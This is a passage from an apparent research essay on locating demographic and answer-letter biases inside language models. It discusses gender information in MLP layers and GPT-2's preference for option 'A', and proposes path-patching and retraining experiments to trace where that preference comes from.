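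Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case of localisation in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They found that information about a patient's gender is concentrated in the middle MLP layers. But this information isn't a bias in itself, since a model needs it to choose the right pronoun. A single fact may be easier to locate than the many ways a model uses it.

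Chandna and colleagues' edits show where in the network an intervention can change the two biases, for some wordings and with some side effects. Their fine-tuning experiment shows that new text can change which edges matter, but it doesn't show which text originally produced the biases.

The instability across wordings suggests a test for anchored bias, since all of Li and Gao's prompts used the same template. Repeating their search with "Options:" instead of "Answer Choices:", or with a few words added before "Answer:", would show whether neuron 9,1853 still contributes to the bias when the template changes.

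### Finding the first step and the training text

To find where GPT-2 first computes its preference for A, a researcher would have to work backwards. They could start from neuron 9,1853 and use path patching to find the heads and MLP layers that activate it at the colon, then find what drives those, and continue until no earlier component matters. The comparison prompt would have to give A no lead, or there would be no difference to trace.

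GPT-2's preference for A might not originate in a single component. If the model favours A partly because "A" is a common first word, many parts of the network could each contribute a little, possibly including the MLP layers' output biases.

Finding where in training the preference comes from requires more than one trained model. A researcher could begin with the five Stanford models from *Same behavior, different mechanism*. If all five also answer A on Li and Gao's prompts, the preference doesn't depend on the random starting point and must come from the data or the design. Separating those two would require training the same design on different text, for example with lettered lists removed. If the model still answered A, it couldn't have learned the preference from such lists, and the article "a" would become a more likely source.

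*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* applies a similar approach to fine-tuning, comparing the bias of models trained with different targets. The comparison can show how fine-tuning affects a preference for certain letters, but GPT-2 acquired its preference without fine-tuning.
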